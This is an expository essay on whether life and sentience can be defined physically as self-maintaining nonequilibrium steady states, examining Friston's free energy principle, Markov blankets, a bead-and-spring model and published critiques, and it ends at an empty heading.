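# Can life and sentience be defined physically, as nonequilibrium steady states that maintain themselves?

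## What would a physical definition of life or sentience have to do?

A physical definition of life would pick out living things using only terms from physics and statistics, such as flows of energy, probabilities and boundaries, without mentioning cells, genes or metabolism. A physical definition of sentience would do the same for the capacity to sense or, on a stronger reading, to feel. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed one influential and much disputed candidate, the free energy principle. Roughly, they claim that any system with a steady state and a certain kind of statistical boundary will behave as if it were inferring what lies beyond the boundary and acting to preserve itself. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that life, or at least biological self-organisation, is almost inevitable wherever things interact over short distances.

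Biologists have no agreed definition of life against which to check a physical one. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in about three sentences. They received 68 answers and used three language models to score how closely each pair agreed. The answers formed a continuous spread of views, and no single definition was generally accepted.

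### Kinds of definition

The strictest sort of definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything in the class meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is in the class. A single counterexample can refute either claim. Fire processes energy but is not alive, so processing energy is not sufficient for life. Mules are alive but sterile, which is a problem for the working definition NASA has adopted, "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life* includes a physical criterion in its short list of such failures: life is out of thermodynamic equilibrium, "but so is much else".

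Counterexamples can't refute a stipulative definition. Euclid defines a triangle as a plane figure with three straight sides, and a wobbly triangle on a blackboard doesn't prove him wrong. Someone could likewise stipulate that "alive" means "has a steady state and a certain type of boundary", but we would learn nothing about cats from that definition.

In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Machery (2012) distinguishes two kinds of definition that aim to describe the world. Classificatory definitions only have to sort cases correctly, while causal definitions must also explain why the members of a class have the properties they have. "Featherless biped" separates humans from other living animals fairly well but explains none of their properties, whereas "H2O" separates water from other liquids and also helps explain why it boils at 100°C. Machery complains that people who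 try to define life often don't make clear which kind of definition they want.

A physical definition of life has to be explanatory to be worth much, because biologists can already tell living things from nonliving ones in nearly all ordinary cases without statistical physics. It might explain why organisms hold together, recover from disturbance and respond to their surroundings, and why these abilities occur together.

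### Equilibrium and steady state

If gas is sealed in a rigid flask and left on a shelf, its temperature and pressure eventually stop changing. The molecules keep moving, but the proportion of them at each speed stays the same, and there is no net flow from one place to another. In this state, called equilibrium, a film of the molecules would look just as plausible run backwards.

In a bath with the tap on and the plug out, the water level rises until outflow matches inflow, because water drains faster the deeper it gets. The level is then as constant as the pressure in the flask, but only because water keeps flowing through, and it falls if someone turns off the tap. The bath is in a nonequilibrium steady state, a condition in which a system's statistics stay constant while energy or matter keeps flowing through it. Unlike a film of the flask, a film of the bath looks wrong in reverse, because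 the water leaps up into the tap. The bath also recovers from disturbance. If someone scoops out a bucketful, the level returns to where it was, so even a nonliving system can do something that looks a little like self-preservation.

A cell is a far more elaborate case. It typically holds more potassium and less sodium than the fluid around it, and its molecular pumps burn fuel continuously to maintain the difference. Without fuel, the concentrations inside and outside drift together, and a cell that reaches equilibrium is dead. Unlike the bath, a cell also builds its own pumps, and definitions of life by self-production start from this fact.

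A steady state is constant in a statistical sense. A cell's chemistry fluctuates from moment to moment, but the share of time it spends in each condition stays the same. Physicists call this distribution the steady-state density.

### From Schrödinger to Friston

In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how organisms can stay orderly for decades without violating the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, entropy, loosely a measure of disorder, does not decrease in an isolated system. His answer, as Bender and colleagues summarise it, was that organisms are not isolated and that they create and maintain their order by generating entropy in their surroundings.

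The chemist Ilya Prigogine later gave the name "dissipative structures" to patterns that persist by consuming energy and raising the rate at which their environment produces entropy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) classes organisms as dissipative structures, but it also gives nonliving examples from physics and chemistry. These include the regular rolling cells that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below, and the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture can oscillate between colours. Prigogine's idea explains how order can last without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, but not what distinguishes organisms from nonliving dissipative structures.

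Friston opens his 2013 paper with Schrödinger's question about how physics and chemistry can account for events "within the spatial boundary of a living organism", and he focuses on the word "boundary". He had earlier argued that living systems must minimise a statistical quantity called variational free energy, because otherwise their states would disperse and they would cease to exist. He concedes that this was somewhat tautological. In 2013 he reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists, in the sense of having a boundary and a settled long-run pattern, will *appear* to minimise free energy and so to make inferences about its world.

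The reversal leaves unexplained how living order gets started. As Millidge and colleagues explain, users of the principle generally take the steady state as an axiom and study how a system behaves once it is there, not how it got there.

### The Markov blanket

Friston's boundary is a Markov blanket, an idea he took from the study of probability networks. Suppose a gardener works in a closed office next to a greenhouse and knows the greenhouse only through a thermometer dial on the office wall. The air temperature affects the dial, and the dial affects what the gardener does, so over a year the temperature and the gardener's behaviour are closely correlated. But on some days when the dial reads 18 degrees, the air is really at 17, and on others it is at 19, and the gardener has no way of responding to the difference. The dial is a Markov blanket between the air temperature and the gardener's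 behaviour because, once the reading is known, neither helps predict the other.

Organisms also act, so we can give the gardener a valve that controls a heater in the greenhouse. Influence now runs in a loop from air to dial to gardener to valve and back to air, so the blanket must include both the dial and the valve. Friston calls the air temperature an external state, the dial a sensory state, the gardener's condition an internal state and the valve an active state.

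A blanket of this sort is defined by statistical dependence, so a physical wall does not guarantee one. If a warm draught comes under the office door, the dial and the valve no longer screen off the greenhouse, even though the walls have not changed.

Friston suggests that the surface of a cell may form a Markov blanket, but says that a candle flame cannot have one, because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Machery recalls the biologist John Maynard Smith's point that a flame keeps a constant form while its molecules constantly change. A flame therefore looks like a nonequilibrium steady state, and the definition can exclude it only by requiring a Markov blanket.

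Friston's central lemma is that a system with a blanket and stable long-run averages "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity". This gives a sufficient condition for a system to appear to maintain itself. A definition of life would need two further claims: that everything that appears to maintain itself in this way is alive, and that everything alive appears to do so. Friston leans towards adding these claims when he searches a simulated "primordial soup" for structures that satisfy what he calls the criteria for life. Yet he also holds that almost all real systems with stable averages meet these criteria, which seems too broad for a test for life. He adds that a full account would have to deal with evolution, development and DNA, and that his abstract treatment may supply only a metaphor for processes on those timescales.

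### Two senses of sentience

The gardener's dial is a sensory state in the technical sense, and it would still be one if a thermostat replaced the gardener. In the weak sense of "sentient" common in the physics papers, a system is sentient if it has internal states that respond to its sensory states, so the thermostat qualifies or comes close. In the stronger sense used in ethics and the philosophy of mind, a sentient being has phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a toothache.

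Responsiveness and experience can occur separately. A person in deep, dreamless sleep adjusts their breathing to the carbon dioxide in their blood and presumably feels nothing. A dreamer may feel a great deal while responding to almost nothing in the bedroom. A physicist who has defined responsiveness therefore needs a further argument to extend the definition to experience.

Life and consciousness are separate things to define, at least in ordinary thinking. Beisbart and Reuter (2021), in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?*, tested ten features that people might associate with living things. Consciousness scored low on every measure. Few participants mentioned it, and most did not think that all living species have it. A definition of life could be adequate without addressing sentience.

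### Doubts about defining life

Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, argue that it is too early to define life. Before molecular theory, people could define water only by listing properties they noticed, such as being wet, odourless and good for thirst. Such lists can include other substances, and different observers make different lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that alchemists called nitric acid "strong water". Chemists settled what water is by discovering what it is made of, which they could not have done by reflecting on the word. Cleland and Chyba think that if life is a natural kind like water (a category that exists independently of human interests), defining it also requires a theory. If it is not, how to define it will always be a matter of linguistic choice.

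An unexamined definition of life influenced what scientists counted as evidence in the search for life on Mars. In 1976 one experiment on the Viking landers produced data from Martian soil that the head of the biology team later said would, taken alone, almost certainly have passed as presumptive evidence of life. Another instrument found no organic molecules, and many scientists reasoned that without organics there could be no life. Later work suggested that this instrument would have missed a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil. Chemistry without life may still explain the first result. Cleland (2012), in *Life without definitions*, adds that familiar life on Earth is a single example and may be unrepresentative.

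A defender of a physical definition can accept nearly all of this. Friston starts from general assumptions about systems that persist, rather than a list of what organisms have in common, and tries to derive lifelike behaviour from them. Having a sample of only one planet is therefore less of a problem for him than for someone generalising from DNA. The free energy principle would then be the theory Cleland asks for, and the definition would follow from it. But "water is H2O" began as a conjecture that experiments could have refuted, and it distinguished water from nitric acid. A molecular theory that classed nearly every liquid as water would have been useless. The defender still has to show that the systems the theory picks out are the living ones, and Earth's organisms are the only sample available for checking this.

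Machery poses a dilemma that a good theory of life would not resolve, which is that "life" is either the everyday concept or a scientific one. If it is the everyday concept, he argues, the psychology of concepts rules out a definition. People recognise typical members of a category faster than odd ones, which is hard to explain if they are checking each one against a definition. They also take no longer to process "murder" than "kill", as they should if they understood murder as killing plus further conditions. If "life" is a scientific concept, there will be too many definitions. An evolutionary definition suits synthetic biologists, who can watch for evolution in a laboratory, but a probe on another planet could not observe for long enough to apply it. Researchers who build artificial life in software have no use for a definition in terms of molecules. Machery sees no neutral way to choose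 between these definitions, and thinks that combining them only produces another.

The evidence about the everyday concept of life is less discouraging than Machery supposes. Beisbart and Reuter found no feature that people clearly treat as necessary for life. Even for the best candidate, being made of cells, only 36 per cent of participants answered as though nothing could be alive without it, and 52 per cent answered the other way. But when asked what is characteristic of living things, people mostly named visible activities such as growth and breathing, while about two thirds thought that all living species are in fact made of cells and organic matter. Beisbart and Reuter's explanation is that people use the visible signs to point at a natural kind and expect scientists to discover its underlying nature, though their data do not exclude rival explanations. If they are right, the everyday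 concept leaves it to science to say what life is, so the first horn of Machery's dilemma leads to the second.

A physicist can answer the second horn of Machery's dilemma in a way that a specialist in one branch of biology can't, because whatever is alive in any of these fields is also a physical system. A physical condition might underlie the several definitions and explain why they overlap as much as they do. It might also be just one more definition, and the mathematics doesn't settle in advance which it will be. Machery allows in a footnote that a satisfactory answer to Schrödinger's question could be a theory, a set of generalisations true of living things, without a definition. This is probably the safest position for a defender of the free energy principle, although it gives up the claim to say exactly which things are alive.

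Others propose a lower standard. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, argues that definitions of life are tools, which scientists should judge by their usefulness in a given line of research. Abbott and Persson (2026), in *The problem of defining life*, propose grouping things by overall resemblance, with no single feature required. They report that 40 biologists at Lund University split almost evenly over whether viruses are alive, and that their statistical models produced no single set of criteria that both defines known life and helps to identify new forms. Both proposals are sensible ways to live with disagreement, but they are not much help to someone who says that life follows from having a boundary and a steady state, because that claim must hold for every such system, including the awkward cases.

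Five cases are especially useful for testing it:

- A stone lasts for ages and does next to nothing to keep itself going, so persistence alone had better not count as life.
- A candle flame holds its form while fuel and air flow through it, and hardly anyone thinks it is alive.
- Two pendulum clocks on a shared beam can fall into step, so that each one's motion carries information about the other's without any obvious inference.
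- A cell is alive on almost any view, and any definition that excludes it has failed.
- A sleeping person is plainly alive and still responds to some things, but may for part of the night have no experience at all.

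## How does the argument get from a steady state to inference and self-preservation?

Friston's claim that anything with a blanket and a settled long-run pattern will appear to infer its surroundings rests on a derivation that has changed a good deal since 2013. Most of the mathematics is ordinary statistical physics, and a simple mechanical model is enough to follow it. Three beads sit in a row in thick syrup, between two walls. Identical springs join each bead to its neighbour and the two end beads to the walls, and the syrup's molecules push all three beads at random. The outer bead, on the left, represents the external state, and η (eta) is its displacement from its resting place. The middle bead, with displacement b, is the blanket. The inner bead, on the right, is the internal state, with displacement μ (mu). Nobody thinks the beads are alive, so no property that the derivation proves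 they have can be enough to show that something is alive.

### From random motion to a steady state

The derivation begins with the Langevin equation, which physicists use for things that drift and get jostled:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the states together, in this case (η, b, μ). The flow f is the average velocity at each configuration, ω is random noise, and a matrix Γ sets the strength of the noise. In convenient units Γ is the identity matrix for the beads, which means that all three receive equally strong and independent knocks. Their flow is:

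- outer bead: b − 2η
- middle bead: η + μ − 2b
- inner bead: b − 2μ

Each bead has two springs pulling it home, hence the −2, and each neighbour drags it along.

This equation assumes that the noise is Gaussian and has no memory, so past noise doesn't help predict future noise. It also assumes that the system's past affects its future only through its present state. Millidge and colleagues note that a theorist can get around the second assumption by including a summary of the past in the state, although the result is rather unintuitive.

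Nobody can predict a single run of the beads, but the probability p of finding them in each arrangement changes predictably, according to the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = −∇·(fp) + ∇·(Γ∇p)

The term with f describes the flow carrying probability along, and the term with Γ the noise spreading it out, as ink spreads in water. The equation can be proved from the Langevin equation. When the two effects cancel everywhere, p stops changing and the system has its steady-state density. The existence of such a density is an assumption, because some systems have none. For example, beads without springs or walls would wander further and further.

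### Downhill and around

The next step uses surprisal, I(x) = −ln p(x), which is low where the system spends most of its time and high where it seldom goes. For the beads,

I = η² − ηb + b² − bμ + μ² + a constant

This is also the energy stored in the springs, in units of thermal energy. The second derivatives of I make up the precision matrix, whose rows are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2).

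If a system has a steady-state density, its flow takes the form

f = (Q − Γ)∇I

The gradient ∇I points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest, so −Γ∇I runs towards more probable states. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, so Q∇I, the solenoidal flow, runs at right angles to the gradient, along contours of equal probability. Millidge and colleagues illustrate this flow with a cup of coffee that someone keeps stirring after the cream has mixed completely. The liquid circulates while the proportion of cream at each point stays the same. The beads have no solenoidal flow, so Q is zero and they are at equilibrium.

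Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* that a density is steady if and only if the flow splits in this way. Q and Γ can vary from state to state, and the formula then needs a correction term. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that Friston's papers treat both matrices as constant. That is exact for the beads, whose flow is linear, but it is a restriction for anything as nonlinear as a cell.

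If someone pulls the beads out of place, the downhill flow carries them back towards their usual arrangements. Over the long run, this flow exactly offsets the spreading effect of the noise. The argument treats this as self-preservation. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) puts it more dramatically: "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". "Evidence" here has its statistical meaning, the probability that a model gives to some data. If p counts as a model of the sort of thing the system is, then drifting towards probable states raises the evidence for that model.

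The downhill drift is a theorem, but calling it "seeking" is an interpretation, and that interpretation fits the beads as well as it fits a bacterium. It is also close to circular, because p is only a record of where the system spends its time. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a system with a usual range of states tends to return to that range.

None of this depends on the system being away from equilibrium. The beads hold steady without any solenoidal flow, although Millidge and colleagues at one point credit that flow with holding a system steady against dissipation. Friston, Da Costa and Parr correctly describe the balance as one between noise and the downhill flow. A cell does need fuel, and without it the cell's flow would change, and so would its density. But the formula takes p as given, so it has the same form whether or not maintaining the pattern takes energy.

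### The partition and the synchronisation map

With s for the sensory states and a for the active ones, Friston restricts which states can directly influence which. The flow of external and sensory states may depend on η, s and a, but not on μ. The flow of active and internal states may depend on s, a and μ, but not on η. The Markov blanket is a further, statistical condition. If b covers the sensory and active states together, then

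p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Once b is known, η and μ are independent. The derivation assumes that a system divides up this way, which may or may not be true of any given one.

The beads meet the statistical condition. For a bell-shaped density like theirs, η and μ are independent given b exactly when the entry linking them in the precision matrix is zero, and that entry, in the top right-hand corner, is 0. With b fixed, the surprisal is the sum of η² − ηb, μ² − bμ and a constant, so no term mixes η with μ. The η and μ parts each describe a bell curve with mean b/2 and variance 1/2. The mean is b/2 because each end bead is held between a wall and the middle bead, and its average position is halfway between them. The end beads have a correlation of 1/3 if the middle bead's position is unknown, but are uncorrelated once it is known.

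When the middle bead is at position b, the inner and outer beads each have an average position of b/2. If the middle bead is two units to the right, for example, the other two each average one unit to the right. The synchronisation map is the function that converts the average internal state into the average external state for the same blanket state. For the beads, it is the identity function, because the two averages are equal.

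A system can have a blanket without having such a map. The map exists only if blanket states that lead to different external averages also lead to different internal averages. A gardener who sleeps through every reading of the dial is in the same average state whether the greenhouse is hot or cold, so no function could recover the temperature from that state. Da Costa and colleagues work out when the map exists for systems with bell-shaped densities, and under that condition its existence can be proved.

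### The free energy bound

The theorist now assigns to each internal state μ a probability distribution over external states, written q_μ(η). In the bead example, a natural choice is a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1/2. The theory's term for q is "belief". *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) says it uses the word only in the statistician's sense, for a probability distribution that need not have any content that could be true or false.

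Variational free energy compares this distribution with the real one:

F(b, μ) = I(b, μ) + D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

Here I(b, μ) is the surprisal of the blanket and internal states alone, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true distribution of η given b. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal for any choice of q. Statisticians use this bound because they can calculate free energy from a guess and a model, whereas calculating surprisal directly means summing over every possible hidden cause, which is usually impractical. Free energy also equals a penalty for predicting b and μ badly plus a penalty that grows as q differs more from the prior distribution of η, so minimising it looks like ordinary good statistical practice.

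For the beads, ignoring constants,

I(b, μ) = (μ − b/2)² + b²/2

D = (μ − b/2)²

F = 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2

For a given b, surprisal and free energy are both lowest at μ = b/2, where D is zero and q matches the true distribution exactly. The inner bead's flow is b − 2μ, so the bead always moves toward that point. The as-if inference consists entirely of a spring returning the inner bead, after a disturbance, to the position that encodes the best possible estimate of the outer bead given the middle one.

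The outer bead does the same with respect to the inner one. Millidge and colleagues observe that the mathematics is symmetrical for every system the theory covers, so an environment infers its organism as much as an organism infers its environment. People don't ordinarily say that a pond infers the state of its bacteria, but the derivation gives no reason to say only that the bacteria infer the state of the pond. A theorist who wants that asymmetry has to justify it with something outside the derivation.

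### Driving the beads away from equilibrium

So far the beads have been at equilibrium, which a living thing is not. To change that, set the entry of Q linking the outer bead to the middle one at 1/2, and its mirror image at −1/2. The flow becomes:

- outer bead: 2b − 2.5η − 0.5μ
- middle bead: μ − 1.5b
- inner bead: b − 2μ

No arrangement of passive springs could produce these forces, because the inner bead now pushes on the outer one without being pushed back. An experimenter would have to supply energy continuously, perhaps with a motor that responds to the beads' positions.

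Solenoidal flow follows the contours of p, so it leaves the steady-state density unchanged. The driving shows up only in the motion, which now looks different when a film of it is played in reverse. Entropy production measures this difference. With unit noise, it equals the average squared speed of the circulation, (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2) = 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) per unit time, where the 2s come from the diagonal of the precision matrix. Someone watching the film would gain, on average, 1 nat of evidence per unit time that it was running forwards.

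The middle bead's flow no longer contains η, so shaking the outer bead has no effect on the other two. Yet all the statistics are unchanged. Given b, the end beads are still independent and still average b/2, and the synchronisation map and free energy are the same. The inner bead still "infers" the position of an outer bead that cannot affect it. Their positions still match because influence now runs outwards, from the inner and middle beads to the outer one, much as someone could work out where a puppet's arm is by watching the puppeteer's hand.

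This system breaks Friston's restrictions on influence, because the inside affects the outside directly through the term −0.5μ. A system can therefore meet the statistical condition while violating the causal one. Da Costa and colleagues themselves remark that a statistical blanket still allows direct influence between inside and outside.

Even the undriven beads do not quite fit Friston's scheme. The two end beads do not directly influence each other, but both pull on the middle one. The middle bead is therefore neither a sensory state, which the inside may not directly affect, nor an active state, which the outside may not directly affect. A row of four beads fits the scheme, because the bead next to the outer one is sensory and the bead next to the inner one is active.

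### The failure of the original lemma

Biehl and colleagues examined each step of the 2013 argument, using four-state linear systems as counterexamples. Friston had treated his restrictions on which states influence each other as if they guaranteed a statistical boundary, or blanket, but one of these systems obeys all the restrictions and has no blanket. In this system, every state relaxes at rate 1, all eight of the couplings that Friston permits between different states have strength −2/3, and the internal and external states don't influence each other directly. Yet the entry linking them in the precision matrix is −12/85, and a blanket requires it to be zero. The driven beads show that the converse also fails, because they have a blanket but violate the restrictions.

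The central lemma is false as Friston first stated it. In 2013 he had the internal state at each moment determine a belief q, and claimed that internal and active states descend the free energy defined by that q. In one of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples, each of four states relaxes towards zero, and the only coupling is from the active state to the external one. The system has the required blanket and obeys the restrictions on influence. When the active state is a, the external state averages a/4, but the internal state fluctuates independently of the other three and carries no information about them. A belief that depends only on the internal state therefore can't track the external state, and Biehl and colleagues show that no suitable q exists.

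Even where a suitable q exists, it can be a very poor match for the true distribution. Biehl and colleagues show this with a system mathematically equivalent to four beads in a row. They choose a q that is centred on a fixed point m, whatever the internal state. This q satisfies all the equations of the lemma, yet its divergence from the true distribution is ½(m − s/2)², which grows without limit as the sensory state s moves away from 2m.

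In the three-bead example, the sensible choice of q is centred on μ. The inner bead then moves downhill on free energy, but at half the rate the lemma requires, because F is twice as steep as I. The lemma holds exactly only if the centre of q never moves with μ, but then q is a belief that doesn't track anything.

### Friston's reply

Friston, Da Costa and Parr concede that the pattern of influence and the statistical boundary are independent conditions. They say that the principle applies only where both hold, which early versions had not made explicit. They also give a form of flow that guarantees both, with no solenoidal coupling between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other. This form excludes the counterexample with the isolated internal state. It also excludes the driven beads, because the middle bead there no longer responds to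 the outer one and so counts as active.

Requiring both conditions narrows the theory. How many real systems satisfy them is an empirical and mathematical question, which Aguilera and colleagues have studied for linear systems. Biehl and colleagues add that without any solenoidal coupling between different kinds of state, the four kinds form a chain in which sensory states no longer directly affect internal ones. They doubt that the word "sensory" fits in that case. Friston and colleagues answer that the chain may be common where interactions are short-range, and give the example of a bacterium whose surface lies over the filaments of its skeleton.

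More importantly, they attach q to the *average* internal state for a given blanket state, rather than to the internal state at a given moment. The inference then exists "only in expectation", that is, on average. They compare this to how neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but they call it a different proposal. They also question why the belief should be attributed to the interior. The average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it cannot contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks.

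The beads put numbers on this worry. Suppose someone wants to estimate the position of the outer bead:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always guess the resting place | 0.75 |
| Use half the middle bead's displacement | 0.50 |
| Read off the inner bead's actual position with the synchronisation map | 1.00 |
| Use a third of the inner bead's actual position, the best rule available | 0.67 |

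At any given moment, the belief attributed to the inner bead is less accurate than a guess made with no information. The inner bead does carry some information, as the last row shows, but the synchronisation map is the wrong way to read it. A system with many internal states might average out its own noise and do much better, and brains presumably do, but this ability does not follow from having a blanket and a steady state.

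Friston and colleagues reply that the size of the divergence doesn't matter. Adding a constant to a landscape leaves its slopes unchanged, so a system will move in the same way whether the gap between surprisal and free energy is large or small, provided the gap is the same everywhere. They admit that nothing guarantees a constant gap. Even a constant gap would ensure only that the description of the motion is correct. If a belief always placed the outer bead exactly 100 units too far to the right, the gap would be constant and the beads would move just as they do now. The dynamics therefore don't determine which of these beliefs the system holds, and it is the theorist who picks the accurate one.

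Friston and colleagues accordingly no longer claim that self-organisation minimises variational free energy, only that it can always be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". They give the example of a mercury thermometer, which an observer can regard either as a physical system responding to heat or as a device inferring the temperature of the room. Ramstead and colleagues similarly treat the free energy principle as a modelling method, comparable to the principle of stationary action in mechanics. Physicists use stationary action to calculate a ball's path as the solution to an optimisation problem, without supposing that the ball solves it. The comparison is fair and makes the free energy principle much easier to defend, but it also makes the principle harder to use as a definition of life or sentience, because physicists do not use stationary action to separate things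 that obey it from things that don't.

### From states to paths

A later version of the theory, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), does not assume that a steady-state density exists. It assigns probabilities to whole paths, or histories of the system over a stretch of time. It describes a path at any moment by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, which requires noise that varies smoothly. The surprisal of a path measures how much the noise must have pushed the system off course. The most probable path, or path of least action, is the one the system would follow if the noise were zero.

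This version closes the gap that Biehl and colleagues found between influence and statistical independence. If no state's flow depends on both the inside and the outside, and the noise in each state is independent, then internal and external paths are independent given the whole path of the blanket. Four beads in a row meet this requirement, but three do not, because the middle bead responds to both ends. An observer with a film of the middle bead could estimate the combined pull of its neighbours, so learning the inner bead's position would reveal something about the outer bead's.

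The inference again needs a map, this time from the most probable internal path to a distribution over external paths. To ensure that this map exists, the 2022 paper assumes that different blanket paths always lead to different internal paths. It argues that the space of possible paths is so vast that many maps on it have this property, but many maps could still lack it. For example, a gardener who reads only one of two dials would respond identically to many different histories of the pair, and would miss any information available only from the other dial.

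Once the map exists, the rest of the argument follows by construction. The theorists set q equal to the true distribution of external paths given the blanket path, which makes the divergence zero and free energy equal to surprisal. The most probable internal path then minimises free energy because it already minimised surprisal. Biehl and colleagues had noticed that the original lemma becomes trivially true if q may depend on the blanket in this way. In the path-based paper, the theorists say only that internal dynamics look "as if" they are inferring external paths.

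Self-preservation also changes meaning, from returning to the states a system usually occupies in the state-based version to keeping to its characteristic way of moving in the path-based one. Where noise is negligible, the path-based system's actions appear to avoid improbable sensory histories while gathering information about the outside. Friston and his co-authors also classify particles by whether they act and how much noise affects them. The change is attractive for a definition of life because organisms grow, age and die, and a path can include all of that. But a definition based on paths would no longer identify living things as nonequilibrium steady states.

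## Do lifelike systems have the boundary the argument needs?

The derivation assumes a Markov blanket. Three beads in a row have one because of how the springs connect them, but that is no evidence that a bacterium has one. Friston claimed in 2013 that blankets arise almost inevitably wherever things interact over short distances, so a cell would get its blanket from ordinary physics. Researchers have tested this claim mostly on simulated systems, where they can inspect every state.

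### The primordial soup

Friston built his soup from 128 subsystems. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos. Subsystems repel each other strongly at close range, and attract each other more weakly when their electrochemical states agree. Friction slows them down, and another force pulls them towards the centre. Each subsystem's electrochemistry responds to the average state of its neighbours within a distance of one unit. Friston picked a third of the subsystems at random and stopped them from influencing the others' electrochemistry. With most settings, the soup settles into a clump that keeps moving after about 1,000 seconds of simulated time.

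To look for a blanket, Friston recorded which subsystems interacted during the last 256 seconds of a 2,048-second run, and took the eight most densely interconnected ones as internal. He then identified their blanket using a rule from the study of probability networks, which includes everything that directly influences the internal subsystems, everything they directly influence, and anything else that influences the things they influence. That left 82 subsystems outside. On a map of the soup, the eight internal subsystems sit close together inside their blanket, whose active subsystems support its sensory ones. Friston compares this to a cell whose skeleton supports its membrane.

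The picture is less surprising than it looks. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues point out in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that in a dense clump with short-range interactions, a group of neighbours will naturally be surrounded by the things it interacts with. They also object that Friston chose the number of internal subsystems arbitrarily, and counted electrochemical influences but ignored the physical forces between subsystems.

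Friston then tested whether the internal subsystems carry information about the external ones. He summarised the electrochemical activity of the eight internal subsystems and used it to predict the movements of each external one. For comparison, he reversed the external movements in time, which destroys any real correspondence but keeps each movement's rhythm. The internal activity predicted five of the 82 external subsystems better than it predicted any of the reversed ones, and the one it predicted best was the furthest away. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of six or more such successes. The probability of five or more is about 0.0034. Both figures treat the 82 subsystems as independent, although they interact.

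Even with a perfect p-value, Friston's test would show only that the inside and outside are correlated. A blanket requires that correlation to vanish once the blanket states are known, which he did not check. His test would give the same result whether information about the outside reached the inside only through the blanket or by some other route. The rule he used does not establish independence either, because it guarantees independence only in networks without loops, and neighbours in the soup influence each other in both directions.

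He also "lesioned" the clump by stopping some of its subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry, while leaving the physical forces in place. An intact clump kept its almost crystalline arrangement for 512 seconds. When he lesioned the active subsystems, they left the interior, and sensory subsystems moved in. Lesioned sensory subsystems drifted away, and lesioned internal ones migrated out through the blanket. Friston presents this as evidence of autopoiesis, or self-creation. A simpler explanation is that attraction in this soup depends on electrochemical agreement, so cutting the influence that produces agreement also weakens the force holding the clump together. The clump's structure does depend on its activity, unlike a stone's. But this explanation doesn't involve a blanket, and Friston reports no comparison with similar lesions outside it.

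### Linear systems that leak

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the right pattern of influence produces a blanket. They studied linear systems with weak couplings, which are simple enough to analyse exactly or nearly so. The systems obey Friston's restrictions, so the inside and outside never influence each other directly. Let C_ηs be the strength with which a sensory state pushes an external one, and name the other couplings in the same way. If every state relaxes at rate 1 and receives unit noise, the entry of the precision matrix linking inside and outside is approximately

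−¼(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

A blanket requires this entry to be zero, and it usually isn't. In Friston's scheme, a single sensory or active state can influence both the inside and the outside, so both depend on that state's recent values. Those can't be worked out from its present value, so the two sides stay correlated even when that value is known. The undriven beads avoid this because their influences are equally strong in both directions. The end beads also push on the middle one, which creates an opposite correlation that exactly cancels the first.

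Weak coupling leaves little correlation between inside and outside once the supposed blanket is known, but only because it makes every correlation small. If there is one state of each kind and all eight permitted couplings have strength 0.1, the correlation between inside and outside is 0.017, and it falls to 0.005 once the blanket is known. In Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, where the couplings are −2/3, it falls from 0.44 to 0.15. In both cases, about a third of the correlation remains.

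Aguilera and colleagues found few ways to remove the leak. The terms can happen to cancel, the influences can run one way around a ring, or the blanket can have two layers, as in a row of four beads. With stronger couplings, even the rings and double layers generally fail to remove it unless the couplings are perfectly symmetric.

The step from a blanket to free energy requires still more symmetry, because there can be no solenoidal flow between the four kinds of state. In these systems, energy can drive circulation within the organism or within its surroundings, but not across the boundary between them. Aguilera and colleagues think this excludes much of biology, since organisms regulate the flow of matter and energy through asymmetric exchanges with their environment. A cell membrane, for example, has different inner and outer faces.

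They also dispute the next step, from average flow to inference. Over a year, the greenhouse is warming at some of the moments when the gardener's dial reads 18 degrees and cooling at others. The average flow is the average of these rates, which may well be zero. But the average temperature at such moments changes with the reading. Likewise, in the undriven beads, the outer bead's average velocity is zero for any position b of the middle bead, yet its average position, b/2, changes with b.

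The theory's result about descending free energy concerns the average flow, but some of its central papers describe the average state itself as moving that way. Aguilera and colleagues simulated a six-variable system to compare the two. A quantity that followed the average flow drifted at random, while the actual most likely external state did not. In a two-variable example, the system spiralled in towards its resting point while the average flow pointed away from it. The average flow is a poor guide to how the average state moves because it ignores history. It is the same for a dial that has just risen to 18 degrees as for one that has just fallen to 18.

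### The defenders' replies

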